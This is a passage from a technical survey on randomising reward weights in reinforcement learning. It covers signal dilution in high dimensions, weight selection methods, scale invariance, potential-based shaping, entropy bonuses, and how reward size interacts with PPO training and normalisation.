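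The 40% figure is slightly too high because the proof uses only the direction of the first update. Random payoffs produce four equally likely kinds of game. If stag is better whatever the partner does, training always ends with both players hunting stag. If hare is always better, training never ends that way. If matching the partner is best, both end up hunting stag half the time, by symmetry. If doing the opposite is best, the players end up with different choices, even if both were moving towards stag at first. The success rate is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5%, and it takes seven draws to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is still a large advantage over restarts.

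A similar calculation gives a rough figure for Monster-Hunt. Suppose we treat an encounter as a single choice. If a solo encounter is worth more than an apple and more than nothing, going for the monster is better whatever the partner does. If a joint catch is worth more still, the agents also prefer to catch it together. A draw meets all these conditions with probability 1/12, so 35 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one such vector. The probability is the same for the cube and the sphere because the conditions depend only on the signs and order of the weights. The number of draws needed is probably lower, since the vector [5, 0, 0] leads to cooperation without meeting the conditions.

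### Uniform draws in many dimensions

Random draws work well with three features, but recent systems often use 50 or more. Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains a single policy on many reward functions, then gives it the weights for a new task without further training. A neural network produces the features, and the weights usually come at least partly from uniform draws on a sphere. Bendib and colleagues argue that such draws are a poor choice in high dimensions.

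They start from how much the return varies between policies. If policies hardly differ in return under a given reward, it is hard to learn which is best. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the feature expectations across policies, with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d. For a fixed weight vector w, the variance of the return is wᵀΣw. On a sphere of radius 1, the squared weights add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and products of different weights average zero. The average variance is therefore

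E[wᵀΣw] = trace(Σ)/d = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d.

The trace is the sum of the variances of the features. If the four policies A, B, C and O are equally common, each feature has a variance of 3.19, and the variance of the return also averages 3.19. If the designer adds eight features that have the same expected total under every policy, the trace stays at 6.375 but d rises to 10, so the average variance of the return falls to 0.64. With 98 such features it falls to 0.064. Most of the weight is then on features that don't distinguish the policies, which Bendib and colleagues call "signal dilution".

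To fix this, they take the weights from recorded behaviour. They cut 10,000 stretches of random length from the data, add up the discounted features in each stretch, and scale the sum to length 1 to get a weight vector. Of all weight vectors of length 1, this one gives the stretch the highest score. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors (about 20 Gaussians are enough) and draw the training weights from the mixture.

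Bendib and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots: Cheetah and Walker, which move in a plane, and the four-legged Quadruped. Each robot had four test tasks, such as running or jumping, and 10 million recorded steps of data from an exploration algorithm. Seven methods supplied the features: an autoencoder, a model that predicts the next state, two low-rank approximations of the robot's dynamics, two methods that predict their own future features, and forward-backward representations, which learn features together with a policy. With 50 features, the new weights raised test scores by 20% on average. They report 13 wins and two near-ties in 15 comparisons, although seven methods on three robots would make 21.

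The gap between uniform weights and weights from behaviour widened as the number of features increased, in tests with 50, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 features. With uniform weights, scores often dropped quickly beyond 100 features, and on Cheetah and Walker the policies almost failed completely at 750 and 1,000. With weights from behaviour, scores stayed fairly stable. Mixing the two kinds of weights didn't help. A larger share of uniform draws gave worse results on Cheetah and Walker, but made less difference on Quadruped.

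A further comparison separates the use of recorded behaviour from the fitted mixture:

| Source of the weights | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere | 464 ± 60 | 560 ± 42 | 634 ± 124 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 ± 37 | 488 ± 11 | 421 ± 30 |
| Random stretches | 512 ± 24 | 579 ± 25 | 678 ± 43 |
| Mixture fitted to stretches | 579 ± 25 | 611 ± 23 | 704 ± 64 |

Taking weights directly from random stretches improves on uniform weights by 3% to 10%, and fitting the mixture raises the gain to between 9% and 25%. On Quadruped, the gain of 70 points is smaller than the spread of the uniform scores. Using whole trajectories works badly there, probably because the robot struggles to recover from a failure, so the rest of the recording mostly shows the failure.

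### Whether the signal really vanishes

The proposition doesn't fully explain the strong results. Bendib and colleagues show that the average variance approaches zero by assuming that the eigenvalues of the added dimensions shrink towards zero. Their reason is that the environment stays the same while the number of features grows. If each new feature varied as much as the existing ones and independently of them, the average variance would not fall.

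They also measured the average variance on 100,000 stretches of recorded behaviour, and it fell quickly as they increased the number of features, d, from 5 to 1,000. However, they normalise the length of the feature vectors. If that length is 1, then with γ = 0.99 no policy's feature expectations can be longer than 100, so the trace can't exceed 10,000 in any environment. In that case the average variance, which is the trace divided by d, must approach zero as d grows, so the measurement gives little evidence about the environment.

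Multiplying every weight vector by √d raises the average reward variance to trace(Σ) without changing the optimal policies, so a small variance is also harmless in itself. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) already use this scaling, drawing weights from a sphere of radius √d. If uniform draws still work poorly at that radius, the differences between policies must be small relative to the learning errors.

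When the weights are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1, adding features can shrink both the differences between policies and the reward at a single step. The average squared reward is the squared length of the feature vector divided by d, the number of features. The differences shrink faster than the rewards only if the added features vary from step to step in ways that no policy can influence on average. In that case, the critic has to fit many fluctuations that are unrelated to which policy is better. Bendib and colleagues measured the differences between policies but not their size relative to the rewards.

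Another explanation is that randomly drawn training weights are far from the test weights. With d features, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.14 with 50 features and 0.03 with 1,000, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Each training update used 32 weight vectors, or 32 million over a million updates, but in 1,000 dimensions hardly any of these would lie near the weights for walking or running. Weights from recorded behaviour are much closer to the weights for such tasks. Testing the policies on uniformly drawn weights could distinguish the explanations. If training on weights from behaviour helped there too, the cause would be a better learning signal and not just training on more relevant tasks.

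The 20% gain is also measured against purely uniform draws, but mixed draws are common too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* and *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* mix uniform draws with vectors computed from states in the dataset, with a mixing ratio of 0.5. Existing theory doesn't determine which mixture is best. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the optimality result for forward-backward representations requires only that the distribution cover the whole sphere.

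A drawback of taking weights from behaviour for reward randomisation is that they favour what the data already contains. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that rare behaviours may be underrepresented. If the features are never negative, like the events in Monster-Hunt, weights computed directly from behaviour are never negative either, so no draw would penalise anything and the search would never find O in the four-policy example. Imperfect behaviour can still lead to a better policy. For example, policy D from the previous section, with feature expectations (1.5, 3.2), gives weights for which B is optimal.

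### Choosing the weights instead of drawing them

A designer can also use the policies found so far to choose the next weight vector. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) does this with optimistic linear support, a method from multi-objective reinforcement learning that uses non-negative weights that add up to 1.

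In the four-policy example, the method first trains on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives A and C, and then on (0.5, 0.5), where the best known return has a kink. The largest possible shortfall always occurs at a kink, because between kinks the best known return is linear while the optimal return curves upward. The third run finds B, which moves the kinks to (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). Training at those two points finds nothing better, so the search is complete after five runs. Five random draws would find B with more than 95% probability, but they wouldn't prove that the set of policies is complete.

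The proof requires training to reach the optimum, and the number of kinks can grow quickly with the number of features. When several kinks remain untried, the method first tries the one with the largest possible gain. Alegre and colleagues compared this method with random weights on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with four targets. In each state, the agent took the action with the highest value under any of its policies. It solved the problem with five policies when the method chose the weights, but had not quite matched that result with 15 policies trained on random weights.

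Restricting the weights to non-negative values excludes some policies, including O. The restriction is presented as harmless because scaling a reward by a positive factor doesn't change the optimal policy, but such scaling doesn't change the sign of a weight either. Adding a copy of each feature with its sign reversed would bring the excluded policies back, but would double the number of features.

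Zahavy and colleagues instead find the weight vector in a ball of radius 1 for which the best existing policy has the lowest return, train a new policy on it, and repeat until the worst case stops improving. If they searched a cube instead and the features couldn't be negative, the worst vector would always have every weight at −1, so the search would keep returning the same vector. In a ball, penalising one feature more limits the penalties on the others, and the worst vector changes as the set of policies grows.

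In a grid world with several kinds of items, their method needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1 on 500 random test rewards. A baseline with random weights needed seven, and one that rewarded a single feature at a time needed nine. But the method can stop too early. In the four-policy example, it may find A, C and O in turn. With O available, the worst possible return is 0, and no further policy can raise it, so the search ends without finding B. Alegre and colleagues saw the same pattern in Four-Room, where worst-case weights gave the best results for the first five policies, but the results then stopped improving.

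Another option is to let the weights evolve during training. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged by an opponent. The starting weights were positive for helpful events and negative for harmful ones, with random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The sizes came from a log-uniform distribution, which suits features whose proper scale is unknown because it makes a value between 0.1 and 1 as likely as one between 1 and 10.

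During training, weaker agents copied the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, and each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. With perfect training, changes this small would rarely lead to a different policy. But these agents continued training from the copied networks, so a change in the reward weights could also help by speeding up learning. The selection criterion was the chance of winning, which is not a weighted sum of the 13 events.

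Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a population with the game's standard points in place of evolved weights. In a version of the game without opponents, which neither population had trained on, agents with the standard points scored 14 flags per match and agents with evolved weights scored 23. The designers had already supplied a good deal of knowledge by fixing the sign of each weight, since 13 events allow 8,192 combinations of signs and the search started from one.

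## When multiplying the reward by a constant changes nothing

Replacing the weights [5, 2, −2] with [50, 20, −20] in Monster-Hunt multiplies the reward for every event by ten but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Because of this scale invariance, a random search has one dimension fewer than it has weights. The invariance holds only if the agent maximises expected return and nothing else, and only if the constant multiplies the whole reward. Several common training methods break one of these conditions.

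### The proof and the size of the search space

For any policy π and any constant c,

J(π, cw) = cw · μ(π) = c J(π, w).

If c is positive and J(π, w) ≥ J(π′, w), then c J(π, w) ≥ c J(π′, w), so π also does at least as well as π′ under the weights cw.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. Tang and colleagues conclude that in theory any positive C_max gives the same search space. All weight vectors on a ray from the origin have the same optimal policies, and every such ray passes through both the cube with C_max = 1 and the larger cube with C_max = 5. Drawing weights uniformly also gives the same distribution over directions in both cubes, since one is a scaled copy of the other. Only the direction of w matters, and specifying a direction in d dimensions takes d − 1 numbers, which is two for Monster-Hunt's three weights.

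Scale invariance saves some training runs in a grid search. There are 1,330 nonzero vectors of three whole-number weights from −5 to 5, but they point in only 1,154 different directions, so the designer can skip 176 of them. For example, there is no need to train on both [1, 0, 0] and [2, 0, 0]. Scale invariance doesn't save any runs in a random search, because two continuous draws almost never point in the same direction.

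A negative constant reverses the ranking. In the four-policy example, B is best and O is worst under the weights (1, 1), but under (−1, −1) O is best with a return of 0 and B is worst with −6. At c = 0 every return is zero, so every policy is optimal and the agent has nothing to learn. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of all being zero, but a grid of whole numbers includes the zero vector.

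### Games with several players

Multiplying each player's payoffs by a different positive constant doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, because they depend only on how each player ranks its own options, not on how the players' payoffs compare. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves this for games in which the players each choose once, at the same time. The same reasoning applied to expected returns covers longer games such as Monster-Hunt.

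The equilibria also stay the same if we add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other players do. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −50, we can subtract 3 from both of a player's payoffs when the partner chooses stag, and 1 from both when the partner chooses hare. Hare is then always worth 0, while stag is worth 1 if the partner also chooses stag and −51 if not. Stag is still the better choice only if the partner chooses it with a probability above 51/52, about 98%. Tang and colleagues drew four random payoffs, but the equilibria depend only on two differences between them. Since scaling both differences by the same positive constant doesn't change the equilibria either, a single angle, the direction of the vector they form, is enough to determine them.

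Tewolde also proves that, among rules that change each payoff separately, only these combinations of scaling and adding preserve the equilibria of every game. But they can change which equilibrium is better for the players. If each player gets 10 extra points whenever the partner chooses hare, both choosing hare is worth 11 to each player instead of 1, while both choosing stag is still worth 4. This is one reason to score policies in the original game and not by the reward that produced them.

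### Shaping rewards and constants

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, but this practice, known as reward shaping, can go wrong. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts a well-known 1998 case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the rewards repeatedly.

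Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

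Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so the last term is the same for every policy. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. An agent that rides in a circle pays back on the return half whatever it gained on the way out.

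Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding a reward of any other form may change which policies are optimal.

If the task ends, the potential has to be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Suppose a designer ignores this and adds a shaping feature to Monster-Hunt whose potential is the distance between the agents. If the game really ends after 50 steps, the leftover term is 0.99⁵⁰ × Φ(s₅₀), or about 0.6 times the final distance. The agents can be up to eight moves apart, so with a weight of 5 their final positions can change the return by 24 points, compared with 5 for a joint catch.

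Adding a constant b to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping, with the potential −b/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that never ends, it adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, or 100b at γ = 0.99, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also doesn't change when every episode has the same fixed length. At the same γ, every 50-step game of Monster-Hunt would gain 39.5b, whatever the agents did.

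The constant does matter if the agent can end the episode. Take a maze where the exit pays 1 point and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. Leaving after n steps with an extra reward of b per step gives a return of

100b + 0.99ⁿ(1 − 100b).

The bracketed term is positive when b is below 0.01, so the agent should leave as soon as possible. When b is above 0.01, the term is negative and the agent should never leave. Adding a constant just over one hundredth of the exit reward therefore makes the best policy the worst.

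In Tang and colleagues' Escalation game, the agents face a similar choice. According to their appendix, the game ends when one agent steps off the lit path alone, and the partner receives the penalty. Each agent earns 1 point per joint step, so with an added constant of −2, each loses a point on every further joint step. Either agent could stop its losses by stepping off the path without the other.

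### Features that cannot change the best policy

A potential-based shaping feature leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever its weight. Multiplying a potential by 5 or −5 gives another potential, so a weight that seems to penalise the feature heavily produces the same optimal policies as one that rewards it. The feature's expected total is the same under every policy, so varying its weight adds nothing to the search.

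A designer can easily add such a feature by accident. Monster-Hunt has no feature for the distance between the agents, and a designer who wanted one could record either the distance at each step or its change. Recording the distance itself allows the weights to reward agents for staying close. Recording the change as γ times the new distance minus the old one only adds a shaping feature. Leaving out γ barely helps. In a task that never ends, the discounted changes then add up to a fixed amount plus 1 − γ times the sum of the discounted distances. Since 1 − γ is 0.01 here, the weight has only a hundredth of the effect it would have if the feature recorded the distance itself.

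Chance can also make a feature useless. When both Monster-Hunt agents reach the same apple at once, the game gives it to one of them at random. A feature equal to +1 for the agent that gets the apple and −1 for the other averages zero whatever the agents do, so it only adds noise to the reward.

Two features can each be useful but together add a redundant dimension to the search space. If one feature records that the agent ate an apple and another records that it did not, they add up to 1 at every step. Raising both weights by the same amount then adds a constant to the reward at every step, which doesn't change the ranking of policies if episodes have a fixed length. The designer can check for this redundancy by measuring the feature expectations of a varied set of policies and computing their covariance matrix. Moving the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero doesn't change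 the ranking of those policies.

The effect of a useless feature depends on the search method. In a grid search with ten values per weight, it multiplies the number of training runs by ten. Random search needs no extra runs, because the useless weight doesn't affect the direction of the others. When the weights are drawn from a sphere, however, the useless weight makes the useful ones smaller, which is the dilution that Bendib and colleagues described.

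### Which rewards are equivalent

Scaling and shaping the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. In a particular environment, many other changes to the reward do too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which ones, to find out how much behaviour can reveal about the reward behind it.

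A new reward has the same optimal policies as the original if we can assign each state s a new optimal value Ψ(s) such that, for every action that was optimal before, the expected new reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be lower than Ψ(s). A designer can make a bad action far worse than the best one, or only slightly worse, without changing the optimal policies.

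This freedom allows one policy to be optimal across a range of weights that are not multiples of each other. For example, B is optimal under both (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). The other policies' returns differ, with A earning 1.2 and C earning 2.8 under the first weights, and the reverse under the second. If training finds the optimal policy, one of the two draws is redundant. If training stops short of the optimum, the first may lead to a policy like C and the second to a policy like A.

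Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the ranking of all policies, because practical algorithms don't always find the best one. They also describe which changes to a reward preserve a more detailed ranking, which covers every gamble between complete episodes. Apart from changes to rewards for events that can never happen, only positive scaling and shaping with a potential that is the same in every starting state preserve this ranking. Two weight vectors related by these changes are duplicates, but two that only share an optimal policy may still be worth training on separately.

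### Entropy bonuses and reference policies

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the return, as Lu and colleagues did. With H(π) for the discounted total entropy of the policy's choices and α for the size of the bonus, the objective becomes w · μ(π) + αH(π). Multiplying the weights by c then gives

cw · μ(π) + αH(π) = c [w · μ(π) + (α/c)H(π)].

Making the reward ten times larger has the same effect as making the bonus ten times smaller, so the best policy changes.

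If the agent makes a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the best policy chooses the better action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/α)).

This is the softmax rule, where α is the temperature and 1/α is the inverse temperature. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying the inverse temperature by c.

Some methods instead penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy, such as an earlier version of itself. With the usual penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by α, the odds of the better action are its odds under the reference policy times e^(Δ/α). The table shows both cases for α = 1, with a reference policy that chooses the better action 10% of the time:

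| Reward gap Δ | Better action, entropy bonus | Better action, reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

With an entropy bonus, the agent chooses the worse action about once in four tries when the gap is 1 and about once in 22,000 when the gap is 10. An agent kept near the reference policy chooses the worse action most of the time when the gap is 1. If α were also raised to 10, the results for a gap of 10 would match those for a gap of 1.

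C_max now affects the result even in theory. For example, if a Monster-Hunt agent makes a single choice between an apple and an empty square, the gap is the size of the apple weight. With C_max = 0.5 and α = 1, the agent never picks the option it prefers more than 62% of the time. With C_max = 5, it picks that option less than 73% of the time only in the fifth of draws where the apple weight is between −1 and 1. The length of the weight vector is therefore a separate dimension of the search, and it controls how consistently the agent acts on its preferences. A designer who wants to vary only the preferences can draw the weight vectors from a sphere, so that they all have the same length.

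Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged under the entropy bonus, though scaling the reward can change it. Shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, and the softmax rule depends only on the differences between those values.

Dividing the reward term by a measure of its own size can restore scale invariance. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, do this for agents that learn from recorded data and are penalized for straying from the recorded behaviour. They divide by the average absolute advantage, where the advantage is an action's value minus the estimated value of the state. An older method divides by the average absolute action value. Both methods cancel the effect of multiplying the reward by a constant, but in tasks that never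 end, only the newer one also cancels the effect of adding a constant.

If actions are worth about 5 at γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises their value to about 105. The older method then makes the reward term 21 times weaker relative to the penalty, even though the differences in value between actions stay the same. In Park and colleagues' experiments, switching to the newer method raised the best average score from 29.5 to 49.3 with the same value estimates. Neither method is affected by the scale of the reward, so scale can't explain the improvement.

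### When part of the reward is fixed

Designers sometimes keep one term of the reward fixed and randomise the weights of the others. Multiplying the random weights by a constant then changes their size relative to the fixed term, which can change the optimal policy.

In the four-policy example, let the first weight be fixed at 1 and the second drawn uniformly between −C_max and C_max. A is best when the second weight is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 3, and C when it is above 3:

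| C_max | A | B | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 50.2% | 1.3% | 48.5% | 0% |

A bound of 1 rules out C, and a bound of 100 makes B very rare. O never appears, because it is best only when the first weight is negative. Fixing the first weight does remove the redundant scale, since each direction with a positive first weight now corresponds to exactly one value of the second. But the designer has to take the fixed term into account when choosing the bound.

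Agar.io has fixed terms of this kind. In the standard version, an agent that loses mass x receives a penalty of x, which Tang and colleagues left unchanged because the rules of the game define it. They randomised the bonus for eating the other agent, which is w₀ times the mass eaten, with w₀ between 0 and 1. If the agents share their rewards equally and one eats mass x from the other, each receives (w₀ − 1)x/2. This is a loss of x/4 at w₀ = 0.5 and zero at w₀ = 1. In the version without the penalty, each gains w₀x/2, so any positive bonus makes eating the other agent worthwhile. They also randomised the degree of sharing, but this is a mixing proportion and not a weight on an event, so doubling it doesn't rescale the reward either.

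A fixed payment can also stop working when the rest of the reward grows. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. In one existing scheme, agents exchange tokens of fixed value. With tokens worth 1, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does. If the game's payoffs become ten times larger and the tokens stay the same, defecting is better whatever the partner does. Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training in several games, and cooperation under the fixed tokens deteriorated in all but one combination of game and reward schedule.

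In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars that always receive 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, while most of the other reward coefficients are random. Hitting another vehicle at v metres per second subtracts C(1 + 0.1v), with C drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is 2 for C = 1, which cancels the reward from eight waypoints. For C = 0.1 it is 0.2, so a car that hits another vehicle on the way to a waypoint still gains more than it loses. Halving all the random coefficients would make the cars more reckless, because the waypoint reward would stay at 0.25.

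The absolute size of C also matters because a collision ends the car's trajectory if C is at least 0.5, and the car then loses any reward it could still have earned. At 10 metres per second, raising C from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 0.04 to the penalty, but a collision then also forfeits the reward for all later waypoints. Multiplying every reward term by the same constant could therefore change the cars' behaviour, because some values of C would cross the threshold.

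Other driving systems also mix fixed and random terms. *Pictura* (2026) resamples each agent's reward coefficients at the start of every episode, except those on the velocity and time-step terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) penalises a car by a fixed 0.1 for each step it spends above its speed limit, and randomises the limit. Doubling the limit changes when the penalty applies, which changes the feature, so this reward does not fit the linear form with fixed features.

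## How the size of the reward affects training

Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but a neural network may learn a different policy. The critic has to predict returns ten times larger, while the learning rate, clipping limits and entropy coefficient stay the same. Only some parts of PPO cancel the change.

### A PPO update with the weights multiplied by ten

In their gridworld games, Tang and colleagues multiply every reward by 0.1 before training, so a return of 20 points in Monster-Hunt reaches the critic as 2. If the designer then multiplies the weights by ten, it reaches the critic as 20. Suppose the agents are untrained, the critic's estimates are close to 0, and the agents play the same episodes in both cases:

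| Part of the update | With weights ten times larger |
|---|---|
| Value targets | 10 times larger |
| Value loss | About 100 times larger |
| Gradient of the value loss | About 10 times larger |
| Policy gradient, standardised advantages | Unchanged |
| Policy gradient, raw advantages | About 10 times larger |
| Size of a step with the Adam optimiser | About the same |

The value loss is the squared gap between the critic's estimate and its target, so it rises by a factor of about 100, from 4 to 400. Its gradient is proportional to the gap, so it rises by a factor of about 10. These factors are approximate because an untrained critic doesn't output exactly 0. If it output 0.1, they would be 110 and 10.5. *POISE* (2026) derives an exact factor of c² for a related algorithm by multiplying the critic's outputs by c along with the rewards. That result covers only the loss, and training may still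 take a different path.

The policy update depends on the advantages, which measure how much better each action turned out than the critic expected. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) describes how many PPO implementations standardise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Multiplying all the advantages by ten therefore doesn't change the standardised values. Implementations usually don't rescale the critic's targets in this way. For example, *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which applies PPO to a fair-division problem, keeps them at their original size.

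Standardising the advantages also keeps the entropy bonus in proportion to the policy term. With raw advantages, the policy term grows tenfold but the bonus doesn't, so the agents explore less. Tang and colleagues set the entropy coefficient to 0.01, but they don't state in their list of settings whether they standardised the advantages.

Adam, the optimiser they used, divides each parameter's average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so each step moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. This cancels the tenfold increase in the critic's gradient, but the critic's target is still ten times further away.

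The last layer of the Monster-Hunt critic has 64 weights and a bias. If every hidden unit outputs 1, one update at the initial learning rate of 0.001 can move the critic's estimate by 0.065. With only the last layer changing, the estimate takes 31 updates to reach 2 and 308 to reach 20. Each round of training makes four passes over 256 parallel games of 50 steps, in batches of 3,200 steps. This gives 16 updates per round, so the estimate reaches 2 in about 2 rounds and 20 in about 19. Changes in the earlier layers speed this up, but larger targets still take longer.

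Until the critic has learned to predict returns well, its estimates don't separate promising states from poor ones, and the advantages are noisier. Subtracting the batch mean removes only the part of the error that all states share. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) found in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that accurate value estimates matter a great deal. A simple policy-gradient method matched or beat PPO on standard continuous-control tasks once the critic took more update steps per round. The defaults in the four software libraries they list range from 5 to 80 steps.

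Some implementations also limit how far the critic's estimate can move in one round. *REPLICANT* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which moving the estimate closer to its target stops lowering the loss once the estimate has moved by more than a fixed amount ε. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same ε here as for PPO's probability ratio. With ε at 0.2, an estimate that stays within the limit needs 10 rounds to go from 0 to 2 and 100 to reach 20. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), many implementations leave this limit out.

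### Shared layers and gradient clipping

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, which is 0.5 in the gridworlds. If the critic's gradient was already longer than that, a tenfold increase has no effect after clipping. If its length was 0.2, a tenfold increase would raise it to 2, and clipping would reduce it to 0.5.

The policy and the critic are separate networks in the gridworlds, so a large value loss can't directly change the policy's parameters. If the designer clips the two networks' gradients separately, the loss can harm the policy only through poor advantage estimates.

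In many other systems the policy and the critic share layers, and the algorithm adds their losses. Suppose both gradients have length 1 in the shared layers and are perpendicular. Their sum has length 1.41, and clipping it to 0.5 shortens the policy's part to 0.35. If the critic's gradient grows to length 10, the sum has length 10.05 and clipping shortens the policy's part to 0.05. Adam can make the overall step larger again, but it can't restore the balance between the two gradients. The shared layers then learn mainly what helps to predict returns, even though standardising has kept the policy's own gradient the same.

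Tang and colleagues used shared layers in Agar.io. They also raised the clipping limit to 20 and lowered the weight of the value loss from 1 to 0.5. Even with this lower weight, a tenfold increase in the rewards would make the critic's gradient five times larger.

### Why random weights make the problem worse

Random weights produce rewards of many sizes, and the same training settings have to work for all of them. A designer with a single badly scaled reward can fix it once, for example by multiplying it by 0.1.

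Part of the variation in reward size comes from the length of the weight vector. A weight drawn uniformly between −C_max and C_max has a mean square of C_max²/3, so a vector of d such weights has a mean squared length of dC_max²/3. With three weights and C_max = 5, this is 25, close to the squared length of 33 for the original weights [5, 2, −2]. But about 6.5% of draws are shorter than 2.5, and the longest possible vector has length 8.7. The standard deviation of the length is about 29% of its mean with three features and 6% with 50, so the variation in length matters mostly when there are few features.

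How often the features occur can matter more than the length of the weight vector. The vectors [5, 0, 0] and [0, 5, 0] have the same length, but the first rewards eating apples and the second rewards joint catches, which are much harder to get. If untrained agents eat an apple on one step in 20 and make a joint catch on one in 500, the average reward per step is 0.25 under the first vector and 0.01 under the second. The standard deviation of the reward is about five times larger under the first.

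Reward size can also change during a run. In Escalation, a weight of 5 on the number of consecutive joint steps gives 10 points when the count is 2 and 100 points when it is 20. The agents receive the largest rewards only after they have learned to stay together, and by then the critic has adapted to smaller ones.

The size of the reward can bias the search. When training fails because the rewards are too small or too large, the designer sees only a useless policy and may conclude that the weights were unhelpful. Behaviours that depend on rare events are then harder to find than the size of the region of weights that favours them would suggest.

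### Bringing returns to a common size

The easiest remedy is to rescale every weight vector to the same length. This needs no extra data and doesn't change the optimal policies unless part of the reward is fixed. But it doesn't correct for features that occur at different rates.

Linear rewards allow a better correction with little extra work. The designer can run an untrained policy for some episodes, record the discounted total of each feature in each episode, and compute the covariance matrix S of these totals. The standard deviation of the return under any weights w is √(wᵀSw), so the same episodes can be used for every draw of weights. If the totals have standard deviations of 0.3 for joint catches and 1.5 for apples, returns under [5, 0, 0] and [0, 5, 0] have standard deviations of 1.5 and 7.5. Dividing each weight vector by the standard deviation of its return puts both rewards on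 the same scale at the start of training. The correction becomes less accurate as the agents improve, and the divisor needs a lower limit to handle features that rarely occurred.

*ARROW* (2026) similarly scaled each game's rewards when training a single agent on several Atari games, using factors from 0.001 to 1. Without this scaling, the agent learned poorly on games with small rewards. The factors came from earlier training on each game alone, and doing the same for hundreds of weight vectors would take a lot of computation. The developers also tried an automatic nonlinear method, but it reduced performance on individual games.

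Running normalisation rescales rewards during training, usually by dividing them by the standard deviation of the returns seen so far. If it weights all past returns equally, it reacts slowly when returns change. After 1,000 episodes with a return of 1 and then 1,000 with a return of 10, the running mean is only 5.5. The same event also produces a different scaled reward at different times, so the critic has to keep adjusting.

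Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, replace the running average with a Kalman filter, which keeps the influence of new returns above a fixed minimum. They report faster and steadier learning on two standard control tasks, CartPole and LunarLander. However, their method doesn't fully correct for reward size. It divides by the filter's uncertainty about the mean return, which in the simpler version depends only on two noise settings that the designer chooses. Rewards ten times larger therefore give normalised returns ten times larger. The adaptive version estimates one of the two settings from the data, which reduces the factor to roughly 3.2, the square root of ten. Xia and Li chose the settings separately for each task, so their tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

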